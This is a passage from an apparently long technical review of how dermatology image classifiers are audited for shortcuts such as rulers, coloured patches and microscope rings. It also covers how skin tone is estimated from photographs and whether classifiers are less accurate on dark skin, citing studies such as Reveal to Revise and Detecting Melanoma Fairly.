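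The researchers trained the diffusion model on ISIC 2020 images, each described by seven numbers, one for each item on the seven-point checklist, such as irregular pigmentation or a blue-white veil. Another network predicted these numbers. To test an item, the researchers changed its number from 0 to 1, kept the other six numbers, the starting noise and the colour target fixed, and recorded how much the classifier's score rose on the logit scale.

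At first, between 78.5% and 84.8% of the generator's test images had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The random starting noise largely determined an image's final colour, so the team adjusted the noise, which reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Unnoticed colour errors like these could distort an audit of a classifier that responds to colour balance.

Changing the number for one feature also changed other features. Raising the pigmentation number increased a separate network's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its score for blue-white veil by 7.2. A classifier that responds to the pigmentation number may therefore be responding to the veil.

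Rahman and colleagues then tested the audit on control classifiers with known training targets. They trained one to recognise pigmentation and another to recognise blue-white veil, using images with the highest and lowest scores for each. The audit identified pigmentation correctly but failed on the veil, so it did not meet the criterion the team had set in advance.

The control was at fault because only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of at least 0.5, so the two groups differed little in veil and much more in blood vessels. The team built better controls by pairing images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six. The audit then found the correct feature for all 16 controls, while concept activation vectors found it for 11. With labels from a second network, the audit was correct for all 12 controls, but these covered only three features.

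They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses. These classifiers had nothing real to learn, yet the audit found statistically significant responses and ranked the features for them. An auditor therefore needs to compare a classifier's responses with those of such null classifiers, and to account for the scale of the outputs. One null classifier seemed not to respond to any feature, but mainly because its scores barely varied from image to image. After the team adjusted for this, its largest response rose from 0.023 to 0.47 times the typical figure for the melanoma classifiers.

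The effect of the pigmentation number passed this comparison. Changing the number raised the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on HAM10000. The average increase for the ISIC 2020 classifiers was 3.12 logits, enough to raise a probability of 0.10 to about 0.72. The adjusted response was about four times that of the null classifiers. The effect of regression structures did not replicate in the classifiers trained on HAM10000.

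Dermatologists could review, in the same way, counterfactual images generated for classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. The generator would still have to change something in an image to move such a classifier's score, and the reviewers would probably find differences to record. If they recorded an attribute just as often for these classifiers as for a real one, that attribute would be weak evidence of what the real one had learned.

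Rahman and colleagues tested only signs of disease, so their results do not show whether a diffusion model can isolate ink, rulers or hair. Their images were 128 pixels wide, which may be too small to show a ruler's tick marks.

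## Grouping attribution maps to find artifacts nobody had named

An auditor can also search for unexpected artifacts without generating images or listing concepts. The auditor computes an attribution map for each image, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer, and a program groups images with similar maps. If most maps highlight the lesion but one group's maps highlight a corner, the auditor looks at that group's images to see what is in that corner.

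Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced this method of grouping attribution maps, called spectral relevance analysis, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The researchers used the method to find a network that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

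### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation. The network processes an image as usual and produces a score, for example for nevus. The method treats this score as an amount of relevance and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, according to how much each contributed. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used this rule for the middle layers:

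*Rⱼ←ₖ* = *aⱼ*(*wⱼₖ* + γ*wⱼₖ⁺*) / Σᵢ *aᵢ*(*wᵢₖ* + γ*wᵢₖ⁺*) × *Rₖ*

Here *Rₖ* is the relevance of neuron *k*, *aⱼ* is the activation of a neuron *j* that feeds it, and *wⱼₖ* is the weight between them. The term *wⱼₖ⁺* equals the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so a larger γ favours positive contributions. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose neuron *k* supports "nevus" and has a relevance of 2. A neuron that responds to a coloured patch contributes 3 to *k*, and one that responds to an irregular edge contributes −1. With γ = 0, the patch neuron receives a relevance of 3 and the edge neuron −1. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 6, the sum becomes 5, and the two neurons receive 2.4 and −0.4. Both pairs add up to 2 but would produce different maps, so a map depends on the auditor's choice of rule as well as on the network.

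An attribution map is also weaker evidence than a pair of photographs with and without ink, because nobody has altered the image to see whether the classifier's score changes.

### From thousands of maps to a few groups

Spectral relevance analysis has five steps:

1. Take the images of one diagnosis and compute a map for each. Mixing diagnoses would mostly produce one group per diagnosis.
2. Measure the similarity between maps and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
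3. Convert the links into a few coordinates for each image, using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links (the graph Laplacian). Images connected by many links end up close together.
4. Run an ordinary clustering program on these coordinates and plot the images in two dimensions.
5. Inspect the images and maps in groups that lie apart from the rest, and decide whether an artifact explains them.

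Anders and colleagues added a score for choosing which classes to inspect first. It measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within each one, averaged over several ways of clustering the images. They tested it on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday photographs. They checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had artifacts. In the other two sets, it did little better than chance, and some low-scoring classes had artifacts too.

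The search found shortcuts that nobody had listed in advance, such as a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. A person still has to decide which groups reveal shortcuts. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, while the third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but should not be used to identify them.

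### Coloured patches, from cluster to test

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete example with skin images. The team trained a VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, using 80% of the 25,331 images for training and 10% each for validation and testing. On a plot of the training images, those with coloured patches formed an isolated group, though the paper does not give the group's size. Going by Pahde's 184 patch labels, someone browsing the collection at random would see a patch in about one of every 138 images.

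The team then tested whether the patches mattered:

1. They collected images with patches and fitted a concept activation vector that separated them from images without patches.
2. They ran relevance propagation backwards from this vector instead of from a diagnosis. The resulting map showed where the patch was, and they converted it into a mask.
3. They used the masks to cut out patches and paste them into test images.
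4. They compared the network's accuracy on the original and altered images.

They did the same for rulers and skin markers, which they had found in a different way, by looking at the images in which individual neurons contributed most to the output, cropped to the relevant part. The table gives the results for VGG-16. The middle column is the share of the network's relevance that fell on the artifact.

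| Artifact pasted into test images | Relevance on the artifact | Accuracy, eight diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.1% |
| Skin marker | 18.4% | 71.8% |
| Coloured patch | 45.5% | 71.5% |
| Ruler | 24.2% | 68.7% |

Pasting in patches lowered the network's accuracy by 8.6 points, or about 220 of the 2,533 test images. Accuracy fell less in two other networks, from 83.3% to 76.8% in ResNet-18 and from 85.4% to 80.1% in EfficientNet-B0.

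Rulers changed the most predictions, although patches received nearly twice as much relevance. An artifact's share of relevance is therefore a poor guide to how many predictions it changes.

The team acknowledges that the pasted objects may also have covered part of some lesions, which would lower accuracy even in a network that ignored patches. Pasting in plain skin of the same shape would have measured that effect. Accuracy over eight diagnoses also does not show whether the network misclassified melanomas as nevi, which is the dangerous error. The experiment in *S²COPE* is more informative here because it put patches only into malignant images.

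### What else the method surfaced in ISIC images

Anders and colleagues ran their search for unknown artifacts on ImageNet and handwritten digits. They also studied patches in ISIC 2019 because other researchers had already reported them. Their VGG-16 had a test accuracy of 82.15%. To confirm that it used patches, they fitted a concept vector to images with patches and added it to the network's activations. Adding it at layer 10 lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94.

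These averages come from the images the network had trained on, which explains the 0.97. The result also depends on the vector representing only patches. Heat maps for three example images suggested that it did at layer 10. At layer 4, the vector also responded to parts of the moles, yet adding it raised the probability of "nevus" just as much, so the change in probability alone does not show whether a vector represents only patches.

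In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), from the same group, extended the search by training a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 and examining the dataset's melanoma images in four ways. Two methods grouped images, one by their pixel attribution maps and the other by the relevance of neurons in a middle layer. The other two grouped neurons, so that an unusual group would show a feature the network had learned rather than a set of odd images.

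| What the program grouped | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Images, by pixel map | Black ring from the lens |
| Images, by relevance of internal neurons | Black ring, rulers |
| Neurons, by which images excite them | Rulers, white hair |
| Neurons, by their relevance in each image | Rulers, bluish tint |

The team already knew about the black ring, having added an artificial one to 20% of the melanoma images, but finding it does show that the method can detect a strong shortcut. When they put the ring on every test image, the network's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, and the share of non-melanoma lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%.

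Images with rulers formed a group when the program compared the relevance of internal neurons, but they were scattered across the plot when it compared pixel maps. Rulers appear at different places and angles, so their maps have little in common pixel by pixel. The internal comparison used only the highest relevance in each channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same feature across the image), so a ruler's position no longer affected the grouping.

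To find more images with rulers, the team fitted a ruler vector *h* and gave each image the score

*s* = *h* · *a*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) are its activations. Some of the highest-scoring images without a ruler label turned out to show rulers that the labellers had missed. An auditor can use such a ranking to repair artifact labels, which are very incomplete for this collection. It establishes only that the network encodes rulers. The pasting experiment from 2023 is better evidence of reliance, although it used different networks.

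There is no comparable test for the hair or the tint. The tint might come from a camera's colour balance or from ink, but it might also be the blue-white veil, a sign of melanoma. The name "bluish tint" fits all three, but looking at the images in the group could help a dermatologist decide between them.

In the ISIC images, this approach has mostly rediscovered artifacts that people had already found by eye. *Reveal to Revise* calls patches, rulers and skin markers well known. Its most surprising find was in X-rays of children's hands, which a network used to estimate bone age. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and because every hand is scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand. The network had learned to use this difference in size. The team found this by looking at individual neurons, not from clusters of maps.

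### Shortcuts that do not form a group

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, but not which property of those parts mattered. If a network responds to a yellow cast, dim lighting or skin tone, the relevant pixels may lie anywhere in the image, including on the lesion. The map may then look much like one from a network that uses the lesion properly, so there is no reason to expect the affected images to form their own group.

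How the auditor prepares the maps can affect which artifacts the clusters reveal. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of a different digit for each network. They kept the relevance of the red, green and blue values separate, and their clusters separated the coloured digits in most of the networks that had learned to use colour. For the skin images in 2025, the team added the three values together, which discards the information that might reveal a colour cast. Keeping them separate would be easy, but a coloured digit on a black background is much simpler than a slightly yellow photograph of skin, so the result may not carry over.

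Spectral relevance analysis can sometimes detect differences in colour and brightness. In 2025, the team brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The method found this change easily, but the plot of neurons did not show it clearly. For skin, the team warns that a network may use overlapping neurons to represent the colours of a suspicious lesion and natural variation in skin tone, so even a good search of its internals may not separate the two.

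A shortcut can also be too common to stand out. When the team added a burst of noise to half of the heart recordings for one diagnosis, the affected recordings formed a group that did not look like an outlier. Dark borders are so common in ISIC 2019 that an auditor who opens only the small, isolated groups might miss them. The 2025 paper recommends also looking at typical examples from each large group to see the different strategies the network uses for the same diagnosis.

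A network may use only part of an artifact. For the artificial black ring, the maps mostly marked the circle's edge, not the black area around it. Someone who saw only the map might think the network was relying on the skin near the edge.

### Whether people recognise an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help a user who doesn't know which artifact to look for. They built partly artificial datasets containing artifacts they had chosen and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. They then evaluated attribution maps, concept vectors and rankings of the training images behind a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the artifact in advance, especially for artifacts that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution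 maps also sometimes indicated that a network relied on an artifact when it did not.

A colour cast in a skin image is as hard to see as a blur, so a map is unlikely to make someone suspect it. Because of the false alarms, a map that highlights a ruler is not enough to show that the network uses rulers.

The study did not cover clusters of maps. Grouping may make a visible artifact easier to notice, because a highlighted patch that is easy to overlook in one map stands out when thirty similar maps appear on a page. It helps less when the viewer would not recognise the artifact in any of the thirty images, and it cannot correct maps that are all wrong in the same way.

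*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues by arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. A high score would show that an explanation carries information about the shortcut, but an auditor might still not notice it.

Another response is to search inside the network instead of asking people to read pixel maps, though searching activations alone can miss artifacts. Anders and colleagues put a small grey square on 25% of the airplane pictures in a set of everyday images, then used an existing method that looks for outliers along the direction in which activations vary most. Its AUROC for detecting the marked airplanes was 0.50, no better than guessing. Marked airplanes still look like airplanes, so the network has plenty of other evidence to use and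 their activations don't stand out. The same would apply to a typical nevus photographed beside a ruler.

Combining activations with relevance works better. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) divides a layer's activations into groups of directions, each with its own map. One of these groups separated pictures with a watermark in Chinese characters from pictures without it, with an AUROC of 0.909. But the groups that captured shortcuts also contained some valid evidence. The pictures were everyday photographs, and a watermark is a visible object in a definite place, so the result is weak evidence about colour casts.

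### How much a person has to look at

None of the three accounts of the ISIC work reports how many images people inspected or how long it took. *Reveal to Revise* describes the human effort as minimal, and the 2025 paper calls its steps semi-automated. People still have to open the unusual groups and decide whether they show an artifact, check the highest-scoring images before they become labels, and decide which features the network should not use. The 2025 paper recommends that developers and medical experts do this together, because an unusual group may show a rare but valid sign of disease.

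ISIC 2019 has eight diagnoses with a few isolated groups in each, so a first look at the groups would probably take hours, whereas the counterfactual review took each dermatologist roughly 24 hours. Checking the rankings could take much longer, because in the 2025 procedure a person inspects the top images, corrects their labels, refits the vector and repeats until the labels stop changing. An artifact as common as rulers would need many more checks than one that appears on a few hundred images.

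## Skin tone: how it is measured and what subgroup tests found

Auditors cannot use the paired tests that worked for ink to study skin tone, because every photograph of a lesion shows some skin and nobody can photograph the same lesion on both lighter and darker skin. They rely on weaker methods to test whether a classifier is less accurate for some skin tones than for others and, separately, whether it uses the colour of the surrounding skin as evidence about the lesion.

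A classifier could ignore the surrounding skin and still do worse on dark skin, for example because a dark lesion stands out less there. It could also use pale skin as a sign of cancer and be equally accurate on light and dark skin, if extra false alarms in light-skinned patients balanced extra missed cancers in dark-skinned ones.

Pale skin is associated with a higher risk of melanoma. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) cites yearly rates of 23.5 cases per 100,000 white people and 1.0 per 100,000 Black people. It also cites lower survival among Black patients with melanoma, 73% against 88%. A classifier that gave lesions on dark skin lower scores would miss cancers in patients who are already less likely to survive the disease.

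Both questions require an estimate of each patient's skin tone, which most public collections lack.

### Fitzpatrick labels and how far dermatologists agree on them

The Fitzpatrick skin type runs from I, for skin that always burns in the sun, to VI, for deeply pigmented skin that never does. Dermatologists use it to set doses of light treatment. They assign it in person by considering the patient's skin, hair and eyes and asking about past sunburn. A photograph shows little of this, the lighting is often unknown, and the disease may have changed the skin's colour.

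Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) measured how consistently people assign these labels from photographs in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*. Three board-certified dermatologists labelled 320 textbook images. Each pair agreed exactly on 50–55% of the images and to within one type on 92–94%. Labels were especially uncertain for the darkest category, type VI. Of the 30 images that one dermatologist labelled type VI, a second labelled 12 type VI and 17 type V.

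Two companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, also paid crowds of workers to label the images. The crowds' labels correlated with the dermatologists' at 0.83 to 0.88, about as well as the dermatologists' labels correlated with one another (0.84 to 0.86). Some of this agreement arose because the companies used one dermatologist's labels to calibrate the crowds.

The crowds also labelled Fitzpatrick17k, and their labels differed by more than one skin type on about 9% of the images. When the dermatologists labelled 70 of these images, the correlations between their labels fell to between 0.59 and 0.66. Correlations between the crowds' and the dermatologists' labels ranged from 0.32 to 0.63.

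The scale is also coarse, and *SkinCon* (2023), which describes the concept labels used to test MONET, warns that its six types may not capture the full range of human skin. It also reports that PH2 and Derm7pt lack dark skin tones. But the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*, the source of Derm7pt, seemed to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei to cover a broad variety of ethnic groups. This disagreement is hard to settle without skin tone labels.

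### The individual typology angle

The individual typology angle (ITA) is a number that a program can calculate from an image's pixels. It uses CIELAB, a colour system in which *L\** is lightness from 0 to 100 and *b\** runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The angle in degrees is

ITA = arctan((*L\** − 50) / *b\**) × 180/π.

A higher angle means lighter skin. The table gives the usual categories and the Fitzpatrick types that Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei matched to them.

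| ITA | Category | Matching Fitzpatrick type |
|---|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light | I |
| 41° to 55° | Light | II |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate | III |
| 19° to 28° | Tan, lighter half | IV |
| 10° to 19° | Tan, darker half | V |
| 10° or below | Dark | VI |

ITA matches the Fitzpatrick scale only loosely because ITA describes pigment and the Fitzpatrick scale describes reaction to sun. Groh and colleagues note that researchers designed ITA to classify skin colour in Caucasian populations.

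ITA depends heavily on how bright the photograph is. If a patch of skin has *L\** = 65 and *b\** = 18, the angle is arctan(15/18), or about 40°, which is intermediate. If a darker exposure of the same skin gives *L\** = 58 and the same *b\**, the angle is arctan(8/18), or about 24°, which is tan. Near these values, each unit of *L\** changes the angle by about two degrees, so a modest difference in exposure can change a patient's category.

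### Finding healthy skin in the picture

A program has to find healthy skin before it can calculate a useful individual typology angle (ITA), because the lesion, hair and dark borders would make the skin seem darker. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, trained a Mask R-CNN to outline the lesion and used the pixels outside it. They discarded lightness and yellowness values more than one standard deviation from the mean and calculated the image's ITA from the rest.

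They applied this method to the 10,015 ISIC 2018 images (the HAM10000 images) and to 4,467 clinical photographs from SD-198. Most images in both sets had angles between 34.5° and 48°, which span the intermediate and light categories. Angles calculated with the program's outlines differed from those calculated with correct outlines by an average of 0.43° on ISIC images and 3.57° on the clinical photographs. These small errors show that the outlines were good enough, but not that the angles matched the patients' skin. On ISIC images, the angles had a correlation of 0.96 with the average brightness of the same pixels, so a dim photograph and dark skin would have produced similar angles.

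Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used a simpler program that removed hair, took eight patches of 20 by 20 pixels from around the edge of the image, and used the patch with the highest individual typology angle. They reasoned that this patch, the lightest, was the least likely to contain lesion or shadow. On Fitzpatrick17k, the program's estimates were within one Fitzpatrick type of the human labels for 60.61% of images, compared with 53.30% for an earlier method that isolates skin by colour.

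Neither figure is impressive, because a program that called every image type II would be within one type on about 69% of the images that have a type, based on Groh and colleagues' counts of Scale AI's labels. Accuracy to within one type is a poor measure of how well a method finds dark skin when most of the images show light skin.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei believed that the patch method also overestimated how many ISIC images show type VI skin. They suspected dim lighting was the cause, but later work suggested that the formula also contributed.

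### Four methods, one set of images

Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, compared four published ways of estimating ITA on ISIC 2018 and found wide disagreement. When they re-ran Kinyanjui and colleagues' method and the patch method, most of the images that the patch method classified as type VI were type II by Kinyanjui and colleagues' method.

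Much of the excess in images classified as dark skin came from the arctangent in the skin tone formula. Skin usually has a positive *b\**, but bluish light or a camera setting can make it negative. For a bright patch with *L\** = 70 and *b\** = −2, the arctangent of (70 − 50)/(−2) is −84°, which falls in the dark category. The arctan2 function, which takes account of the signs of both numbers, gives 96°, which is very light. When Kalb and colleagues replaced arctan with arctan2 in the patch method, 21.6% of all images moved from a darker type to type I.

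After this correction, both methods classified about 99% of the images as showing type III skin or lighter. Only eight of the 10,015 images were classified as type IV or darker by both methods. Those photographs were dark, and a dermatologist who looked at them judged that the skin was probably type III or lighter. Hair and unusual sites such as the tongue and ears also caused errors in the method that outlines lesions. ISIC 2018 may therefore contain no images of dark skin.

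Kalb and colleagues then trained one network, a MobileNetV2, and sorted the same predictions into skin types in three ways.

| How they estimated skin type | Balanced accuracy by type |
|---|---|
| Pixels outside the outlined lesion | Falls from type I to type IV |
| Lightest patch, with arctan | Lower for types I and VI than for types II–V |
| Lightest patch, with arctan2 | Worst for type I and generally better for darker types |

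An auditor could conclude from these results that the network is unfair to darker skin, to the lightest skin or to both extremes, although its predictions never changed.

The algorithm that Groh and colleagues tested did no better against human labels. Its label exactly matched each dermatologist's on 27–40% of the textbook images, and the correlation with each dermatologist was 0.52 to 0.57. Groh and colleagues had chosen the cut-offs between skin types to minimise disagreement with the dermatologists, which favoured the algorithm. On the 70 difficult images, the correlation was close to zero.

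These failures affect audits of artifacts too. If dark corners or hair lower an image's ITA, a group labelled "dark skin" will contain extra images with dark corners or hair. A classifier that handled those artifacts badly would then appear biased against dark skin.

### An estimator trained on colorimeter readings

Comparing one skin tone estimate with another cannot show which is right. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) addresses this by testing estimation methods on synthetic images of skin with known melanin content. Another solution is to measure real skin with a colorimeter, which reads the colour of a surface directly.

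In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) trained a network on colorimeter readings from 64 people at Memorial Sloan Kettering, with a fairly even spread of skin tones. Staff had measured the skin around each lesion three times, and a dermatologist had recorded each person's Fitzpatrick type in person.

The network predicts the three CIELAB values from a dermoscopic image, which the usual formula converts to an ITA. Training penalises the distance between the predicted and measured colours, so the network can learn how cameras and lighting distort skin colour. The team split the data by patient, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

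Each method was scored by its intraclass correlation with the colorimeter on 1,385 images of normal skin. A score of 100% means perfect agreement, but the version used, ICC3, usually ignores a constant offset.

| Method | Agreement with the colorimeter |
|---|---|
| Grouping pixels by colour | 43.6% |
| Lightest of eight patches | 57.6% |
| Network trained on colorimeter readings | 94.1% |
| Repeated colorimeter readings, compared with one another | 98.4% |

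*Detecting Melanoma Fairly* used the patch method, so its labels track real skin colour only moderately. If a constant offset does not count against a method, the older methods' errors must have varied widely between images, so shifting all their angles by the same amount would not correct them.

Correcting the colours first does not help either. Kalb and colleagues compared several methods, including one that adjusts each image on the assumption that its average colour is grey. When Benčević and colleagues tried a similar correction, their Fitzpatrick estimates became slightly less accurate overall. The errors grew for types I, II, V and VI, whose estimates moved further towards the middle of the scale.

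The network that predicts Fitzpatrick type was less successful than the one for ITA. Its weighted kappa with the in-person labels was 53%, against 66% for crowds of people looking at images. It did worst on palms and soles, at 15%, but only 26 images showed them. It was within one type on 85% of images. This figure is more meaningful than the similar one for Fitzpatrick17k, because types I to VI were about equally common in this test, so always answering "III" would have scored only about 51%.

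The team then ran the networks on ISIC 2020 and MILK10k and estimated that type V or VI skin appears in 0.9% of ISIC 2020 images and 0.6% of MILK10k images. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because in testing the network tended to classify type V and VI skin as lighter than it was. They could also be lower, because light images are far more numerous and a few misclassified ones could account for many of the images labeled dark.

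The networks have not been checked against colorimeter readings on images from another hospital's cameras. All 64 people came from one centre, their lesions were benign, and the ITA test used only images without a lesion. The 94% is therefore an upper estimate of how well the method would work on ISIC images, which come from many clinics and nearly always show a lesion.

### Accuracy on light and dark skin

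Several tests have found that classifiers are less accurate on dark skin in clinical photographs. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published the DDI dataset in 2022 to allow such comparisons, with images grouped into skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. Groh and colleagues report that all three classifiers tested on it (ModelDerm, DeepDerm and a network trained on HAM10000) were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

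The HAM10000 network was trained on dermoscopic images, so ordinary photographs were also new to it. That could explain a poor overall score, but it does not easily explain the gap between the two groups of patients, because the change affected both.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained a network on the images of skin types I and II among 4,316 photographs of growths in Fitzpatrick17k. Its AUROC was 0.872 on types III and IV and 0.835 on types V and VI. This matches an earlier finding by Groh and colleagues, who reported that networks do better on skin types close to those in their training images.

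Kinyanjui and colleagues found no such gap. They trained a DenseNet-201 on each of their collections and plotted its accuracy against ITA. For ISIC 2018, the slope was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.001 per degree. For the clinical photographs, the slope was −0.002, with an interval from −0.003 to −0.001. This interval excludes zero, although the paper describes the result as no particular trend. In these photographs, accuracy was about 8 points higher on skin 40° darker, the opposite of the usual concern. Other researchers, including Attia and Mukherjee, sometimes cite the paper as evidence of worse accuracy on dark skin, but its results do not show that.

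Attia and Mukherjee's results on dark skin differ between their two networks. They trained the same architecture twice on HAM10000, once on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions and once on the full, unbalanced set. They tested both networks on their HAM10000 test set and on their 100 ISIC images of dark skin.

| Training images | Accuracy, HAM10000 | Accuracy, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 1,548 images | 84.8% | 64.0% |
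| Unbalanced, 6,998 images | 74.3% | 82.0% |

The network that did better on HAM10000 lost about 21 points on dark skin, while the other gained about 8. With 100 images, each dark-skin figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points, which is too small to explain the whole difference between the two figures. A study that tested only one of these networks could have reported a large gap or none, depending on which one it tested.

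Attia and Mukherjee attribute much of the first network's drop in performance to unfamiliar images. They compared each image's internal features with those of the training images and classed 37 of the 100 as too different. The network's accuracy on the other 63 was 81.0%, which implies it got only about 13 of the 37 right. Unfamiliarity may explain the errors, but it does not make them less harmful to patients. The comparison also does not show whether the skin tone or the camera was unfamiliar.

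### Why the studies disagree

The rarity of dark skin in the datasets explains much of the disagreement, because a gap can't be detected without images of dark skin. ISIC 2018 probably has none, so when Kinyanjui and colleagues found no trend in performance with skin tone there, they were comparing light skin with slightly less light skin, in brighter and dimmer photographs. The tests that found a gap used DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, which include dark skin. Scale AI labeled about 13% of Fitzpatrick17k as types V and VI.

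Errors in the skin tone labels make this problem worse. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on light skin and 70% accurate on dark skin, and 100 of a collection's 10,000 images show dark skin. A labelling program marks 80 of those 100 images as dark, but also marks 10% of the light-skin images as dark. Its "dark" group contains 1,070 images, of which 80 show dark skin. The classifier's accuracy is 88.5% for this group and 90.0% for the rest, so the measured gap is 1.5 points instead of 20. If 2,000 of the images showed dark skin and the program had the same error rates, the measured gap would be about 12 points.

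The mix of diagnoses can also create or hide a performance gap between skin tones. Kinyanjui and colleagues used clinical photographs covering 136 diseases. If the light-skinned patients happened to have harder diagnoses, the classifier would appear to do better on dark skin. When Kalb and colleagues trained on lighter images and tested on darker ones, each way of estimating ITA put a different mix of lesions into the test set, which changed the results by diagnosis.

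Raumanns and colleagues studied sex and age by training on controlled mixes of patients and testing on one balanced set. The same design would separate some of these causes. Raumanns and colleagues also cite a study in which a commercial network trained mostly on images of men showed no significant difference between the sexes.

A version of Raumanns and colleagues' experiment for skin tone instead of sex would show whether more images of dark skin would close the gap or whether lesions on dark skin are harder to classify. The researchers could choose from 3,012 malignant lesions in women and 4,062 in men. If 0.9% of the ISIC 2020 images show type V or VI skin, and melanoma is as common among them as in the other images, the collection has about 300 images of such skin, including about five melanomas. Missing one of the five would lower sensitivity for that group by 20 percentage points.

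The best-supported conclusion is that some classifiers do worse on dark skin in clinical photographs, partly because their training data included too few dark-skinned patients. Public dermoscopic collections cannot yet show whether the same is true of dermoscopic images.

### Whether classifiers use the colour of the surrounding skin

To test whether a classifier relies on skin tone, auditors change the skin in an image or check whether the outputs depend on skin tone, because accuracy by skin tone cannot show this. When Attia and Mukherjee replaced the skin around each of 150 lesions with six synthetic tones, the network trained on balanced images changed its answer in 19.8% of the 900 combinations, and its melanoma probability varied by 0.25 on average across the six versions of a lesion. Darkening only the skin around one harmless lesion raised the probability from 0.46 to 0.90, which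 would have changed a correct answer to a false alarm.

These swaps show reliance on the background, but the program's lesion outlines overlapped with dermatologists' outlines by only 42% on average, so the program sometimes replaced part of a lesion or left original skin around it. The images also kept each lesion's colours unchanged, although a real lesion looks different on dark skin.

The network may also have been responding to darkness rather than skin tone. The counterfactual audit, which found darker background skin, could not separate the two either. Attia and Mukherjee tried to group their test images by ITA but gave up because the "dark" ones often showed shadows, hair, dark lesions or other artifacts.

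Evidence from outputs alone is weaker still. Reimers and colleagues measured skin colour in one corner of each image, where a dark border would count as dark skin, so the dependence they found may not be on skin tone. Janizek and colleagues drew ink dots on synthetic skin and found a different effect, in which skin tone changed how a model responded to the artifact.

An auditor can vary a photograph's exposure, though not the patient's skin tone. Photographing each lesion at several brightness levels, on patients with both light and dark skin, would show how much of the classifier's response to a "dark" background comes from lighting. Colorimeter readings taken at the same visit would measure skin tone independently of the photographs.

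## Planted artifacts: checking the audit methods themselves

Researchers could use colorimeter readings to check programs that estimate skin tone, but they usually have no correct answer for checking methods that find shortcuts, because nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on. They therefore insert an artifact into training images at a rate they choose, train a network on those images, and see whether an audit method detects the artifact. They can also check that the method does not detect the artifact in a network trained without it.

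### Why skin images suit this kind of test

People have labelled rulers, patches and ink in the public ISIC collections, so a team can try a method on a planted artifact and then on natural ones in the same images. An artificial ring or timestamp also looks plausible in a dermoscopic photograph, since real photographs contain similar objects.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds noise, a square in a fixed place or a square in a random place to ISIC training images, and varies how strongly the artifact correlates with the diagnosis. In the test images, the artifact appears equally often in both classes. Some versions contain two shortcuts, each tied to a different class. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) turns DermaMNIST, a set of small skin images, into a shortcut benchmark called Decoy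 DERM, with images from 28 to 224 pixels wide. Both papers use their planted artifacts to test ways of correcting networks. MONET's benchmark planted signs of disease by choosing which images to include, without editing any.

### A ring on melanoma images

In August 2026, Rane and colleagues published a planted test of their own audit method, ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts). They removed the 795 images with a natural microscope ring from ISIC 2019 and divided the other 24,536 into training, validation and test sets. They then made nine altered versions of the data by adding an artificial ring to 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images. They trained ten VGG-16 networks, one on each altered version and one on the images without rings.

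To measure how much each network relied on the ring, they compared its balanced accuracy on test images with rings, placed as in training, and on the same images without them. The difference grew from 0.2 points for the 10% network to 7.0 points for the 90% network. These differences look small because only the melanoma images changed, while balanced accuracy averages over eight or nine diagnoses. For the 90% network, the share of melanomas recognised fell by roughly 60 percentage points without the rings.

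Even this result understates the reliance, because the test never puts a ring on a harmless lesion. When Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues put a ring on every test image, their network classified most non-melanoma lesions as melanoma.

### Reports of artifacts the network never saw

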